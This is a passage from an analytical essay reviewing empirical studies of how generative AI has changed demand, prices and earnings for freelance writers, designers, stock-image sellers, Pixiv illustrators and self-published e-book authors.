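Writing postings fell by 30% and writers' earnings by only 5%, which seems hard to reconcile even if the second figure is too low. Part of the explanation is that clients don't hire for every posting. In the data that Demirci and colleagues used, clients hired someone for as few as a quarter of their postings. Suppose clients post 100 jobs and hire for 25. If 21 postings disappear, mostly from people who were only testing prices, hires might fall only to 23.

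Demirci and colleagues found that postings for automatable work became more complex and offered higher pay as their number fell. If hires fell by 21% and average pay rose by 10%, total pay would fall by 13%.

Finally, the average loss per freelancer can understate the fall in total spending because some freelancers leave. Hui and colleagues measured the average loss, and could see only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023. If total spending on writing falls by 13% and 8% of writers quit, those who stay lose only about 5% on average. A 2023 study that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review provides some evidence that this happened. It found that both jobs and active freelancers declined in writing and translation, with jobs declining faster. Total spending is the better guide to absorption because displaced workers who join the platform have to share it with everyone already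 there.

### Were postings falling anyway?

Freelance platforms did well during the pandemic, so the decline could partly be a return to normal. Postings fell across the board. According to the working paper, weekly postings in a typical country fell by about two fifths for writing after ChatGPT's launch, but also by over a fifth for data entry. Comparing the two would mislead if a general slump hit writing harder, which might happen if companies cut their marketing budgets first.

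Given the timing, a general slump is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Hui and colleagues found that writers and the comparison group had followed similar trends before ChatGPT, and that designers' losses began earlier, when the image generators came out. They also found losses when they compared the affected freelancers with themselves in the same months of the previous year to rule out seasonal effects.

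The estimate for image work is less reliable. Graphic design's share of all postings rose from 22% to 24% after image generators arrived, because demand for other types of work fell even more. The 17% fall is relative to data entry, video and audio work, so a different comparison group could have given a smaller fall or none. Data entry is also an odd choice for a comparison group meant to be unaffected by AI. If AI reduced demand for it too, the study understates the losses in writing and design.

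### Which work lost and which gained

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report an analysis of about three million postings from January 2021 to September 2023, which two of them conducted with other researchers. Demand for work that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50% below its earlier trend, with the largest drops in short jobs. Demand for machine-learning skills rose by 24%, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. Total demand on the platform kept growing, unlike in Demirci and colleagues' data, but demand for writing fell in both studies.

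The growth in machine learning and chatbot development offers little to displaced office workers. This work is technical, not creative, and clients asked for fewer beginners even in the types of work that AI makes more valuable.

Translation shows a similar divide within one occupation. After Google Translate added a language pair, ordinary translation jobs in that pair fell by 13 to 20%, while jobs that required creative adaptation held steady. Translators' prices barely changed, but they earned less because they had less work. On a design contest website, an automatic logo maker took over the simple contests and many lower-ranked designers left, while higher-ranked designers kept competing in the complex ones. In both cases, the easiest work, where newcomers usually start, disappeared first.

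Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024) found in *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* that freelancers placed fewer bids after ChatGPT's launch and changed which jobs they bid for. The published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, reports that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their earlier fields and towards higher-value contracts.

This makes sense for each freelancer but doesn't create more contracts. Suppose 100 writing jobs attract ten bids each. If a fifth of the jobs disappear and the total number of bids stays the same, each remaining job attracts 12.5 bids. If unsuccessful bidders then bid for better-paid work, competition rises there as well. A freelancer with good reviews may win some of those contracts, but a former claims processor has no reviews.

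*AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) cites research in which some freelancers who worked with text began bidding for coding jobs because ChatGPT had made coding easier. AI can therefore help people enter a new field, although these freelancers were leaving creative work.

### Top-rated freelancers

Hui and colleagues found no sign that a strong record protected freelancers, although in a superstar market the best performers should be the last to suffer. Among writers without Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, jobs fell by about 1.7% and earnings by 5.4% on the researchers' scale, compared with about 4.1% and 14% among those with the badge. In design and image work, the badge made no significant difference, but people with higher past earnings lost more.

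*Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, exaggerated this last result. The study also measured past earnings on the log-like scale, so a writer with twice the past earnings lost about 1.2% more income and 0.35% more jobs. The release instead quotes Hui as saying that every 1% increase in past earnings brought an additional 1.7% fall in monthly income, which would mean that a writer who had earned 60% more than a colleague lost all their income.

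Even the corrected gap may come partly from measuring losses in percentage points. If AI cut every writer's chance of finding work by a tenth, a writer who used to find work in 30% of months would lose three percentage points, while one who found it in 10% would lose only one. Top-rated freelancers are probably busier, so their proportional loss may have been about the same as other freelancers'. Writers with more past jobs did not lose significantly more, which is evidence against this explanation, but whether or not it is right, a good record did not help.

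One possible reason is that AI helps weaker freelancers produce work closer in quality to that of the best. Hui and colleagues also note that better freelancers charged more per job and did not cut their prices much, which would have made a cheap substitute more attractive to their clients. The researchers could not observe who used AI, so they could not test either explanation.

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) converted the text of Upwork profiles into numbers and measured how well the profiles and the freelancers' hourly rates predicted client demand. After ChatGPT's release, profiles became less important in predicting demand, and price became more important, in the types of work more exposed to AI. According to *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, skilled freelancers were less likely than others to change fields or move to higher-value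 contracts, because they had more to lose by leaving their specialism.

These results don't contradict Rosen's explanation of superstars, because a copywriter sells each text to only one client. The badge doesn't single out stars, since about a third of the freelancers in the study held one. The finding is more relevant to ordinary skilled work, where it suggests that years of practice now earn a smaller premium.

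### Upwork in 2026

These studies mostly cover the first year after ChatGPT, when AI was much weaker than it is now. The most recent evidence is in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), which compares Upwork postings with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. Three of the six researchers work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. OpenAI sells the software, and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so both companies would like readers to conclude that AI and freelancers work well together. The data are still the best available on Upwork's recent history.

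Content-writing postings on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of all postings between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, video and animation postings grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace. But the marketplace was shrinking, and if total postings fell by a quarter, the number of video and animation postings stayed about the same.

The report also gives each type of work's share of postings in the first half of 2026 and the change over the previous year, so readers can calculate the earlier shares.

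| Type of work | Share of postings, early 2025 | Share of postings, early 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | down 31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | down 20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | down 11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | down 1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | up 16% |

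Together, these five types of work made up 22.8% of Upwork postings in early 2025 and 23.2% a year later. Creative work kept its share only because video grew while writing and illustration declined. Video may eventually decline too, since AI video tools became good later than AI text tools did.

The pattern fits the idea that clients now do some of the work themselves. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, and video and animation about 1%. Of 63 types of work, 43 either had relatively heavy ChatGPT use and lost share on Upwork, or had light use and gained share. The other 20 did the opposite, so substitution explains only part of the change.

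Chin and colleagues put more weight on AI-related postings, which call for AI skills, require AI tools, or involve improving AI output. Fixed-price budgets for these jobs were about 52% higher than for other jobs of the same type posted in the same month. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore seem to reflect more work rather than higher pay per hour. If fixed-price jobs also took 41% more hours, the budget per hour would be only about 8% higher.

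More hours would help someone who needs a full-time income, but many AI-related jobs are not creative. Building chatbots and machine-learning models was the largest group, at 17.8% of the tasks in AI-related postings in 2025, while AI-generated writing lost share. A typical creative job on the list combines AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics, which requires skills most office workers would have to learn.

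### Freelancers in Bangladesh and Kenya

Much freelance work goes to people in poorer countries, where clients can hire at lower rates. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelancers, with 13 in both groups. Eleven of the 16 thought it was mainly replacing others, such as beginners, people who did not update their skills, or people in other fields.

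One of them, a student, said local designers had an informal rule against charging less than five dollars for a logo, but people now charged one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then template websites and AI. Another designer said AI took at most fifteen minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. At two dollars a logo and fifteen minutes each, a designer would earn $64 for filling 32 orders in an eight-hour day.

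Clients also use AI as a bargaining tool. A marketing freelancer said that when she asked clients why their offers were low, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too." The threat alone was enough to lower the price. Other clients do the easier part of a project themselves with AI and hire a person for the rest. One web developer said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a project with AI and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it.

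Hasan calls the situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the price falls along with the time the work takes. This matches the earlier model in which competition passes savings on to buyers. Hasan proposes this explanation but does not measure it. Only three of the 30 participants described price pressure directly, 25 were students, and the accounts of what clients thought were second-hand.

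Latif surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them in 2024. Asked how concerned they were about losing work to AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), writers averaged 2.4, developers 2.0, virtual assistants 1.8 and transcribers 1.3. Latif had also built a model that scores how easily AI could do each task, and it ranked writers as the least vulnerable of the four groups and developers as the most. The platform data fit the writers' view better than the model's ranking.

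Latif was surprised that concern was only moderate when other research had found a 24% fall in jobs. One explanation is that freelancers with good reviews attract more work than they can handle, so a fall in demand affects them last. This seems to conflict with Hui and colleagues' result for top-rated freelancers, but the Kenyan evidence consists of workers' opinions, which can change quickly. A software developer whom Latif calls Theo said in March 2024 that clients who had tried AI were coming back because the quality was poor. By the end of September he was struggling to find software work and considering moving into video editing and marketing.

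Theo was not the only one who wanted to switch. A freelance writer and accountant in Kenya said that if AI took over one part of her work, she would move on to the next thing. The Bangladeshi student who described the fall in logo prices had already left graphic design for academic writing, even though postings have fallen most in writing. Switching makes sense for someone who needs income next month, but they have to build a new reputation each time.

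Latif also argues that low wages delay automation, because replacing low-paid workers saves little money. That argument is weaker for text. At GPT-5's launch price, generating a 1,000-word article costs little more than a cent, so a Kenyan writer cannot compete on price alone.

### How much of creative work platforms cover

Platform work is a small part of creative employment. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8.5 million people worldwide had found work through freelance platforms by 2020, and that 2.3 million worked on them full time. Many of them were programmers or assistants. By comparison, the United States alone has over three million people in arts and media occupations.

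Platforms also attract the jobs that are easiest to hand to AI, because clients have to be able to describe a job to a stranger in a few paragraphs. A staff designer who knows the company's products and sits in its meetings is harder to replace. Salaried creative workers have therefore probably been affected less so far than the falls in postings suggest. Hui and colleagues give a similar warning, and add that they could not see freelancers' work outside the platform, so a writer who left Upwork might still be working for her best clients.

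A more serious problem for absorbing displaced workers is that most people earned little on Upwork in the first place. In the sample that Hui and colleagues used to study writing, which also includes the less affected occupations, freelancers earned an average of $181 a month from the platform, and 95% of monthly earnings were $570 or less. Few people in the United States could have lived on that even before AI, so platforms were mostly a source of extra income or a way to start.

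Online freelance platforms may now be a worse place for beginners to start, because postings have fallen most for the simple jobs that let them collect their first reviews. Hasan suggests tracking the share of jobs that new accounts win, which would show directly whether beginners can still find work there.

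## Evidence from illustration and image marketplaces

Upwork freelancers make each piece for one client. Illustrators and photographers can also upload finished pictures to websites where anyone can find them, and beginners can do this without being hired first. AI images began arriving on these sites in large numbers in late 2022. Researchers have since compared the kinds of pictures that AI could easily imitate, or that a site opened to AI, with the kinds that stayed mostly human-made.

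### A stock-image site that opened to AI

Stock-image sites supply ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest. Its buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. Every image costs the same, and its creator gets 33% of the price. If a $30 subscription covers ten images, each image a buyer uses earns its creator about $1 a month.

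In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. For legal reasons, it barred AI images from its "editorial" pictures, which show real brands or illustrate the news. Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images from 1,841 search terms, treating each term as a small market. A search for "tennis ball" returns mostly pictures that AI sellers can compete with, while a search for Starbucks returns mostly pictures they cannot. They compared the two kinds of market using difference-in-differences.

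Goldberg presented newer estimates in May 2026, which appear on the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* page (2026). In the table, 100 is the level each market would have reached without AI images. The AI column is the total minus the human column.

| | Without AI images | Human-made, after AI | AI-made, after AI | Total, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | 100 | 85 | 151 | 236 |
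| Active sellers | 100 | 71 | 76 (AI only) | 147 |
| Images sold | 100 | 72 | 110 | 182 |

These numbers are approximate because the estimates average over many small markets. Some of the 71 sellers of human-made images may also sell AI images.

The site gained because it sold more images, and buyers probably gained from better ones. To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a program on pre-AI images to predict which would sell. On this measure, new images improved by 10% overall and human-made ones by 2%, probably because the weakest human sellers left. Sellers of AI images gained most, with more than half of all sales.

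Human sellers did much worse. Almost three in ten stopped offering human-made images. Those who stayed uploaded about 20% more of them on average (85/71) and sold about as many as before (72/71). They may have been working harder for the same sales, although average uploads would also rise if the sellers who left had mostly uploaded little. In the 2025 estimates, the number of human sellers had already dropped by about 16% in the six months between the announcement and the new policy.

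The growth in total sales is less certain than the loss to human sellers. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often, so they assumed that each image sold in the month it appeared. On that assumption, their 2025 figures imply that total sales rose by about 48%. When they spread the sales over later months, based on a smaller sample, the rise shrank to about 13%. Sales of human-made images fell by about a third either way. Some of the growth may also have replaced sales or commissions elsewhere, since a blogger who downloads an AI image might otherwise have bought a picture from another source or hired an illustrator.

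The comparison would exaggerate the losses if photographers moved into editorial markets to escape AI, because that would raise the numbers in the comparison group. Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they gave more weight to the editorial markets that least resembled the open ones, so the bias is probably not large.

Sales of human-made images also became more concentrated within each market. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares, so a market with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. The index for human-made images averaged about 1,400, equivalent to about seven equal sellers. The arrival of AI raised it by about 540 points, to the equivalent of about five equal sellers.

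Goldberg and Lam suggest that legal rules can help human sellers. A picture of a person needs that person's written release, which is harder to provide for an AI image that happens to resemble somebody. In their 2025 estimates, human sellers left markets for pictures of people slightly less often than other markets (20% against 24%). But sales of human-made images fell by just over 30% in both, so the rule seems to have kept some sellers from leaving without protecting their sales.

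### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site with more than 100 million registered users, where artists post drawings in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics). Viewing is free. Artists make money from subscriptions to extra work, commissions and self-published books, so they depend on viewers noticing them.

On 3 October 2022 the US company Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at anime-style images and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of comics. A comic has to show the same character in panel after panel, but NovelAI, given the same instruction twice, drew a guitarist with different shirt buttons and a different guitar.

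Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to compare about 675,000 illustrators with about 60,000 comic artists. All had posted before the launch, and the data run from April 2021 to March 2023. The two groups followed similar trends until the launch, after which illustrators' uploads fell 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The average illustrator posted about 1.6 times a month, so this amounts to about one fewer post every six months.

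The most productive 1% of illustrators, who posted more than 12 times a month, cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half increased theirs by about 7%. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches or details. They also think studies of popular artists exaggerate how much the average artist withdrew.

Uploads by commercial illustrators fell 14.3% relative to those of commercial comic artists, while uploads by other illustrators fell 9.4% relative to those of other comic artists. Kim and colleagues count illustrators as commercial if more than half of their earlier posts linked to sites that sell subscriptions, books or commissions. Commercial illustrators kept up their uploads slightly better than other illustrators did, but commercial comic artists' uploads rose by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists. Some of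 the gap may therefore reflect better conditions for commercial comic artists, perhaps because large comic conventions were returning after the pandemic.

Only 0.49% of established illustrators and 0.27% of established comic artists used AI for more than half of their later posts. Illustrators who joined after the launch produced almost 90% of all AI content on the site. AI thus brought new people into illustration without making existing illustrators much more productive.

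#### Lost attention and direct competition

Kim and colleagues tested two explanations for the fall in uploads. The first is that viewers paid less attention to each human-made picture. Pixiv users can bookmark posts to save them, and the researchers knew the date of every bookmark. After the launch, human-made illustrations received 28.5 to 32.4% fewer new bookmarks per month than if they had kept pace with comics. An artist who posts 10% less and gets 30% fewer bookmarks on each post gets 37% fewer in total. This estimate is less reliable than the one for uploads, because bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute the August gap to an unusually large comic convention.

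The second explanation is direct competition over the same subjects. Most Pixiv posts are fan art of a franchise such as Pokémon. For each franchise, the researchers divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it:

$$\text{AI invasion} = \frac{\text{AI illustrations per month, after launch}}{\text{all illustrations per month, before launch}}$$

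If fans used to post 1,000 pictures of a game's characters a month and AI users now add 300, the index is 0.3. The index ranged from nearly zero for the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen* to about 0.6 for the video game *Genshin Impact*.

Human illustrators lost more where AI images were more common. The estimates imply that a franchise with an index of 0.5 had about 45% fewer bookmarks per post than one with almost no AI images, but only about 7% fewer uploads. The link with bookmarks is strong, but the one with uploads is only marginally significant (p = 0.075). Artists apparently kept drawing for the franchises they liked even as their audience shrank, which fits the earlier entry models, where people accept less money for work they enjoy.

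The illustrators most exposed to AI adapted only a little. Among the most exposed 15%, the share of tags that were descriptive ones favoured by AI users fell by about two percentage points, from about 20%. Artists whose franchises had attracted the most AI images also drew a wider range of franchises, but the average number they drew in a month rose by only 0.06. Drawing more franchises is a sensible hedge for artists who can already draw several casts of characters well, but it is less practical for beginners.

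### Artists who withdrew their work

Artists also withdrew work for reasons other than lost viewers. The art site DeviantArt launched its own image generator, DreamUp, in November 2022 and by default made its members' work available as training data. It reversed the default two days later, but many artists had already stopped posting or closed their accounts. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared digital artists with makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, whose work AI could less easily replace. The site had featured work by everyone in both groups, and none of them used AI. Digital artists published 21% fewer works than they would have if they had followed the craft makers' trend.

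This number is somewhat fragile. A simpler statistical method gave a fall of 12% that was not significant, and part of the gap arose because the craft makers published slightly more than before. More usefully, Lin also looked at 1,467 of these artists who posted on Instagram as well. The digital artists among them posted less on DeviantArt but showed no significant change on Instagram, so they seem to have kept making about as much art and shown less of it on DeviantArt.

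Lin found that 11% of artists on DeviantArt had adopted AI, far more than on Pixiv, but she counted anyone with even one work tagged as AI. Established artists who adopted AI published 55 to 60% more works. Newcomers who used AI also published a lot, but each of their works drew fewer downloads.

Photographers reacted similarly on Unsplash, a free stock photo site. In 2020, well before image generators were good enough to compete, it released 25,000 images for training commercial AI. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, photographers whose pictures were included later uploaded about 40% fewer new images than similar photographers whose pictures were not, and were more likely to leave. The gap widened after August 2022, when AI image tools became widely available. The included photographers' Instagram activity did not change significantly. They were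 also three times as likely to join Unsplash's paid service, which bars AI training on its images, so some of the drop in uploads may have come from photographers seeking better terms.

*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, by Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose, studies the Chinese art site Lofter, which introduced an image generator in March 2023. The launch reduced uploads by more than 15%, and they stayed down for at least six months even though Lofter withdrew the tool within a month, according to the Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026). (Lin cites an early version of the study that put the drop at 40 to 50%.) Popular artists and those who also used other sites cut back the most. Only 7% of artists' complaints were about how the tool worked, and the rest were about being replaced, poor quality and copyright.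 When a rival site, Graffiti Kingdom, banned AI art, uploads there rose for about two months before returning to normal.

These withdrawals matter less for jobs than the crowding out on the stock-image site. An artist who moves her pictures to another site or puts them behind a paywall has not lost a customer and may be protecting her income. Lost Pixiv bookmarks and stock-image sales are better evidence of weaker demand, because they depend on what viewers and buyers did.

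### Earnings, comparison groups and newer tools

None of these studies measured what artists earned. Kim and colleagues note that Pixiv artists also sell on other sites, which their data do not cover. If income followed bookmarks, an illustrator making $500 a month would drop to about $350. The loss could be smaller, because casual viewers probably leave more easily than paying subscribers. It could be larger for illustrators who live on commissions, since customers can generate pictures themselves. Illustrators in surveys report losing commissions to AI.

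The comparison groups are imperfect too. AI made up 4% of comics on Pixiv, so it may have hurt comic artists a little, and the study would then understate the damage to illustrators. If bored viewers switched from illustrations to comics, the study would overstate the damage. Using craft makers on DeviantArt as a comparison group has the same problem. The studies all found that human-made images lost ground, but I would not put much weight on whether the fall in uploads was 10% or 20%.

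The larger problem is that the tools have changed. The Pixiv data end in March 2023 and Lin's in December 2023. In March 2025 OpenAI released a much more popular image generator inside ChatGPT, which could redraw a user's own photograph in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. Starting from an existing picture also makes it easier to keep a character looking the same, which removes much of the protection comic artists had in 2022. A repeat of the Pixiv study would therefore probably need a different comparison group.

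I know of no equally careful study of these newer tools, but illustration's shrinking share of Upwork postings suggests that demand has kept falling. Stock sites also face a new threat, because their customers can now make pictures in the same chatbot that writes their text. Goldberg and Lam thought customers were less likely to do this in the market they studied, where buyers pay partly for a reputable source and clear rights. That is probably still true of large companies, which have more to lose from a lawsuit than bloggers do.

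### What a newcomer faces now

The stock-image site took in many new sellers, but selling there is a poor way to earn a living. At $1 a month for each image in use, a seller needs about 3,300 images in use at any time to earn $40,000 a year. Goldberg and Lam found that 73% of images had never sold. If the other 27% of her images each had one buyer, she would need to upload more than 12,000. AI lets her make that many, but it lets other sellers do the same, and the site rejects images that are too similar.

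On Pixiv, newcomers who draw by hand compete with AI users who post far more often. About 133,000 illustrators joined in the six months after NovelAI's launch. The 17% who used mainly AI made about 55% of the newcomers' illustrations, because they posted 15 times a month and the others three. Among established artists, a recent human-made illustration got about 75 bookmarks a month and an AI-made one about 63. If newcomers' illustrations did as well, an AI user's new posts would collect around 950 bookmarks a month, compared with around 225 for someone who draws by hand. Few in either group were trying to make money; fewer than 2% regularly linked to a site where they could sell something.

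The withdrawal of established artists does not leave much room for newcomers. On the stock site, about ten AI-made images replaced each human-made image that disappeared. Well-known illustrators can keep their work away from AI companies and still find customers, but former office workers new to the field rarely can, because they have to show their pictures publicly to become known. Many artists build a portfolio on DeviantArt, where game and animation companies look for employees.

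Newcomers have better chances with subjects that AI images have not yet flooded. Goldberg and Lam estimated in 2025 that sales of human-made images fell by about 23% in small markets and 38% in large ones, and by 2026 they had found that human sellers were moving into niches. But a small market has few buyers, so it can support only a few of these sellers.

The most promising opening is in pictures that require the photographer to be present, such as those of a product launch or a local protest. The site does not allow AI images in its editorial markets, where about 82% of new images sold before AI arrived, against 24% in the markets it later opened to AI. But this work requires a camera, access to events and some sense of what editors want, and the site could change the rule that protects it.

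## Evidence from the book and music markets

Researchers can study revenue more closely for books than for pictures, because at least one large publisher tracks daily sales of most e-books on Amazon. One team studying these e-books found that writers who were publishing before ChatGPT have not cut back, and another found that new books mostly earn less than new books used to.

### Three times as many books

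Amazon sells about two thirds of the world's e-books and lets people sell them without a publisher. The number of new e-books appearing there each month was about 100,000 until mid-2022 and over 300,000 in late 2025, according to the May 2026 version of Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, travel releases grew ninefold, self-help fivefold and romance threefold, but literature and fiction grew by only 30%.

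The two economists ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram, the AI detector used in the fiction experiment. They found almost no AI in books from 2020 to 2022, which suggests the detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The share of new books containing AI then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025. If 60% of 300,000 monthly releases contained AI, 120,000 did not, which is about as many as all the e-books released each month in late 2022, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The AI books therefore seem to have added to the human-written ones rather than replaced them.

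Most of these books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for them, so they counted readers' ratings, which track sales closely, and adjusted for how long each book had been out. Books containing AI received about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Most of the gap comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. In a separate sample of eight narrow categories, writers who first published after 2022 used AI in over 40% of their books, against about 10% for returning authors, and the returning authors who used it most had previously attracted the fewest readers. When the researchers compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to between 35% and 40% of its original size. The gap also narrowed each year, apparently because the models improved.

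Releasing more books can produce more good ones even if the average book gets worse, as Waldfogel argued about albums. Suppose 1,000 books come out in a month and 100 are worth reading. If AI raises the number to 3,000 and 150 are worth reading, the share of good books halves but readers have 50 more of them. Reimers and Waldfogel found something like this among less popular books. The 200 most-rated new books in each category each month got no more use than before, but lower-ranked books did.

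Reimers and Waldfogel have lowered their estimate of how much AI increases consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay for them. In the January 2026 version of their study, they estimated that AI could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. They had not yet tested which books contained AI, so they based the estimate on the whole surge in releases and on a long-run state of the market. By May they could compare each year's releases with and without the AI books, and they put the gain at 0.4% for 2023, 3% for 2024 and 7% for 2025. The 2025 figure could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. In the latest revision, they describe the gain only as modest.

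A modest gain for readers suggests that authors as a group have little extra money to share. The 7% gain is in consumer surplus, not spending, but if spending on new books had also grown by 7% while their number tripled, the average new book would earn 64% less. That drop would come mainly from the many AI books that hardly sell, so it does not show whether human authors lost income.

Reimers and Waldfogel looked for such losses in output. They collected all 479,650 e-books released since 2008 in the eight categories, which range from romantic fantasy to sports biography, and followed authors who had first published between 2010 and 2022. These authors released more books from 2024 on, and the latest revision finds that their output without AI held steady. Unlike illustrators on Pixiv and sellers on the stock-image site, established authors did not cut back.

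### What each book earns

Authors can keep writing while their books earn less. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines revenue from self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and thrillers. Three of the four researchers had also run the blind test in which readers compared AI excerpts with work by trained writers. The team drew a random sample of e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding those with very few sales, and matched 14,419 of them to daily sales up to June 2026.

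One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales records. Publishers may welcome evidence that AI books hurt sales, because a US judge has suggested that such evidence could decide copyright cases against AI companies. But the researchers chose the books without looking at their contents, so the publisher's interest is unlikely to have affected which books they chose.

Pangram checked the full text this time. The researchers put a book in the "substantial" group if the detector flagged more than 25% of its text. The table covers each book's first 90 days on sale, plus any advance orders. The last column is each group's share of revenue divided by its share of titles, scaled so that the average book is 100.

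| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Revenue per book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None detected | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 115 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 95 |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 57 |

A book with substantial AI text therefore earned about half as much as one with none. These figures are averages over more than three years, during which AI books rose from almost none of the copies sold in the sample in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Over the whole period, they made up 10% of the best-selling 5% of books, which was less than their share of all books.

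#### Why the growth figures mislead

Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of released books in the study's sample grew 38.3-fold, the number selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. These figures imply that revenue per selling book fell by 54%. But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty, and much of this pattern would have appeared without AI.

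Suppose authors publish 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. Total revenue in the first quarter is $100,000. By the thirteenth quarter, which is early 2026, 1,300 books are on sale. The 100 new ones earn $100,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $120,000. The number of books has grown 13-fold but revenue only 2.2-fold, so average revenue per book has fallen from $1,000 to $169, even though a new book earns as much as it did at the start.

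The revenue figure doesn't show that the market grew 8.9-fold either. In early 2023 most readers were buying books released earlier, which the sample leaves out. Some of the later growth came from those readers moving on to newer books.

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the launch revenue of books released in 2023 and 2025, counting only books that sold at least one copy. They measured every book over its first 90 days, so a decline in sales as books age could not lower the average. They repeated the comparison using only books with no detected AI text, so that poorly selling AI books could not lower it. Revenue per book in this group fell in seven of the eight genres.

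This is the best evidence so far that AI books reduce what human authors earn per book, but other factors could have contributed. Launch revenue rose in 2024 before it fell, and reader spending may have weakened for other reasons. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that revenue per book rose by 35% for books without AI text in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common, which makes a general slump less likely. But this is only one genre, and fantasy may have been in fashion.

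The detector is another source of doubt because an earlier version missed almost all the fine-tuned excerpts in the researchers' previous experiment. The version they used here has a reported miss rate of 0.14%, but some books in the "no AI" group may still contain AI text. If those books sold poorly, human authors' losses would look larger than they were.

Each week the researchers listed the 25 best-ranked books per genre in their sample. Where AI books were rarest, books with no AI text held about 88% of these places, and where AI books were most common, about 63%. This drop is less informative than it looks. Some of it is arithmetic, because a group that makes up more of the books tends to fill more of the 25 places. The lists also rank only the sampled books, so a book on one may not be an Amazon best-seller.

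#### The authors who use AI

The sales records also show what newcomers might earn with AI. The top-selling AI book sold 80,431 copies for $643,000 in its first year, and the fifteenth-largest seller brought in at least $220,000. Eight titles under one pen name brought in $1.7 million in the year after that name's first AI book. Amazon deducts its commission from these sums before paying the authors. Most AI books sold very few copies, as in the superstar markets described earlier.

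Few authors seem to have turned AI into steady production. Researchers had at least three months of follow-up data on 824 authors who released a book with substantial AI text. Of these, 385 released another, and 287 of the 385 raised their monthly output. The most productive quarter of the 385 published about 60% of the group's later AI books. Some of them released dozens of books a year, and a beginner who writes two has to compete with them for readers.

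Genre fiction may be especially open to AI because its readers like familiar writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. These phrases, whether borrowed or coincidental, covered 42% of the text of the best-selling AI books, 37% of best-selling self-published books without AI, and 19% of prize-winning fiction. More distinctive writers may therefore face less direct competition from AI, but the American author survey showed that they also work in a poorer market.

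### Do the two book studies conflict?

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human-written books and their average readership stayed about the same, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that such books earned less.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books studied | All categories of Amazon e-book, including those nobody reads | Self-published genre fiction with some sales |
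| Text checked for AI | A 1,000-word preview | The whole book |
| Measure of success | Number of ratings, adjusted for age | Copies sold and revenue in the first 90 days |
| Result for human-written books | Number and average ratings stable | Revenue per book down in seven of eight genres |

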